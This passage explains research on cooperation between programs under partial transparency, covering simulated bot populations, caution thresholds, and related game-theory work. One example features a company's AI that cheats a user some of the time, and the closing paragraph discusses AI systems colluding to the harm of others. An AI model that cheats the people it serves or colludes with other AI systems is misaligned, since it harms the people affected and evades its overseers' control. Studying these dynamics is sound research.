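A simulation tested which equilibrium a population would reach from each of 1,000 random starting mixes of programs, with programs that earned more than average becoming more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation, and in 955 of them CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived.

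The result depends somewhat on the choice of programs. Adding two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. That troll helps DefectBot and hurts DupocBot, so DupocBot spreads very slowly once it becomes rare.

### How much evidence a program needs

To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues adapt each program to take a belief about its opponent as input. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of all the opponents that the original would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least α, its *caution* level. At α = 0.8, for instance, the adapted DupocBot cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to opponents that DupocBot would cooperate with. Unlike the original, it can be exploited, because its actual opponent may be one that DupocBot would not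 cooperate with.

The beliefs are based on a measure of distance between programs. A program at distance d from the true opponent gets probability proportional to e^(−d/T), so closer programs get more probability, and a higher T spreads the probability more evenly. The experiment uses two distances. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents against which two programs act differently. The code-based distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

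The transparency level t is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the belief removes on average. It runs from 0 in the base game to 1 under full transparency. The lowest levels at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, to the nearest hundredth tested, are:

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Code-based signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
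| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency increases. At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioural signals, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47, while at t = 0.48 every simulated population reaches full cooperation. The same jump occurs at the other thresholds. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they cycle and cooperate about 20% of the time. At a caution level of 1, programs cooperate only under certainty, which requires full transparency.

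### Where the thresholds come from

These thresholds can be reconstructed from the eight programs' outcomes against one another. For example, behavioural signals with T = 1 give a transparency level of about 0.54. A program facing DupocBot then receives a belief that its opponent is DupocBot with probability 67%, TitForTatBot, OBot or CupodBot with 9% each, DefectBot with 3%, and one of the other three programs with 2% in total. DupocBot would cooperate with itself, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which together have a probability of 77%. Two DupocBots therefore cooperate at a caution level of 0.7 but not at 0.8.

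At 0.8, cooperation depends on TitForTatBot instead:

| Program | True opponent | Probability of an opponent it would cooperate with | Action at caution 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | TitForTatBot | 86% | Cooperate |
| TitForTatBot | DupocBot | 95% | Cooperate |
| DupocBot | TitForTatBot | 84% | Cooperate |
| DupocBot | DupocBot | 77% | Defect |
| TitForTatBot | OBot | 76% | Defect |

Two TitForTatBots are in equilibrium here, because no other program on the list can defect against TitForTatBot and still get its cooperation. As transparency falls, the 84% in the third row drops too, reaching 80% at a transparency level of about 0.47. Below that, DupocBot defects against TitForTatBot, which still cooperates. A principal facing TitForTatBot can then get 4 by switching to DupocBot, and the equilibrium disappears.

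The last row of the table is more surprising because having less information protects TitForTatBot. Under full transparency, TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot and OBot exploits it, so two TitForTatBots are not in equilibrium. At a transparency level of 0.54, TitForTatBot is uncertain enough about OBot that TitForTatBot defects.

### What the thresholds depend on

The thresholds exist because the programs add up probabilities, so one should be careful about reading them as the amount of information that cooperation requires. In both families of signals, only the true opponent is at distance zero, so it has the highest probability in the belief unless transparency is exactly zero. If the programs acted on the most likely opponent instead, every result for full transparency would hold at t = 0.01. Duclaux and colleagues mention that other rules are possible but don't test them. They also give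 every program in a game the same caution level, so a principal can't submit a more or less cautious version.

The results also rely on the researchers' assumption that DupocBot's search fails against DBot and EBot. Whether it does depends on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. If the search succeeds, there is no longer a single threshold at the higher caution levels. Fully cooperative equilibria then appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and return at higher ones. Under full transparency the assumption matters less, since 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation without it.

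An older model measures transparency in a way that relates more directly to incentives. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, try to explain why people cooperate in one-shot games with strangers. Their players believe that if they intend to cooperate and then change their minds, the other player will notice with some probability and defect. Suppose that a player puts this probability at r and expects the other to cooperate with probability β. Defecting gains 1 and loses G·r·β, so cooperating is better if

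r·β > 1/G.

If β is 1, this is essentially the condition for forged scores. This condition concerns the chance of noticing a deviation, whereas t measures how well a program can identify its opponent. The example with the two companies shows how much the two can differ.

Whether more transparency always helps in the model of Duclaux and colleagues is an open question, and in other settings it can do harm. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the company is honest, each side gains $25,000, but the company could take everything. Alice can simulate the AI for $7,000. In the cooperative equilibrium, she simulates it five times in six and the company cheats only 7% of the time, which leaves both better off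 than if she kept her money in the bank.

But they also prove that in some games the ability to simulate makes both players worse off, because cooperation depends on one player's privacy. For example, suppose Bob can join a venture that pays him and Alice $1 each, but joining also commits him to a $3 bet on whether she can guess a number he has chosen. If her chance of guessing correctly is one half, the bet is fair and he joins. If she can simulate him for free, he is sure to lose the bet, so he stays out and both get nothing. In other games, both players do best when simulation is neither free nor too expensive.

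When transparency helps two agents cooperate, their cooperation can harm everyone else, as when sellers keep prices high. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion. A designer who wants to prevent collusion may prefer to let the agents know less about each other.
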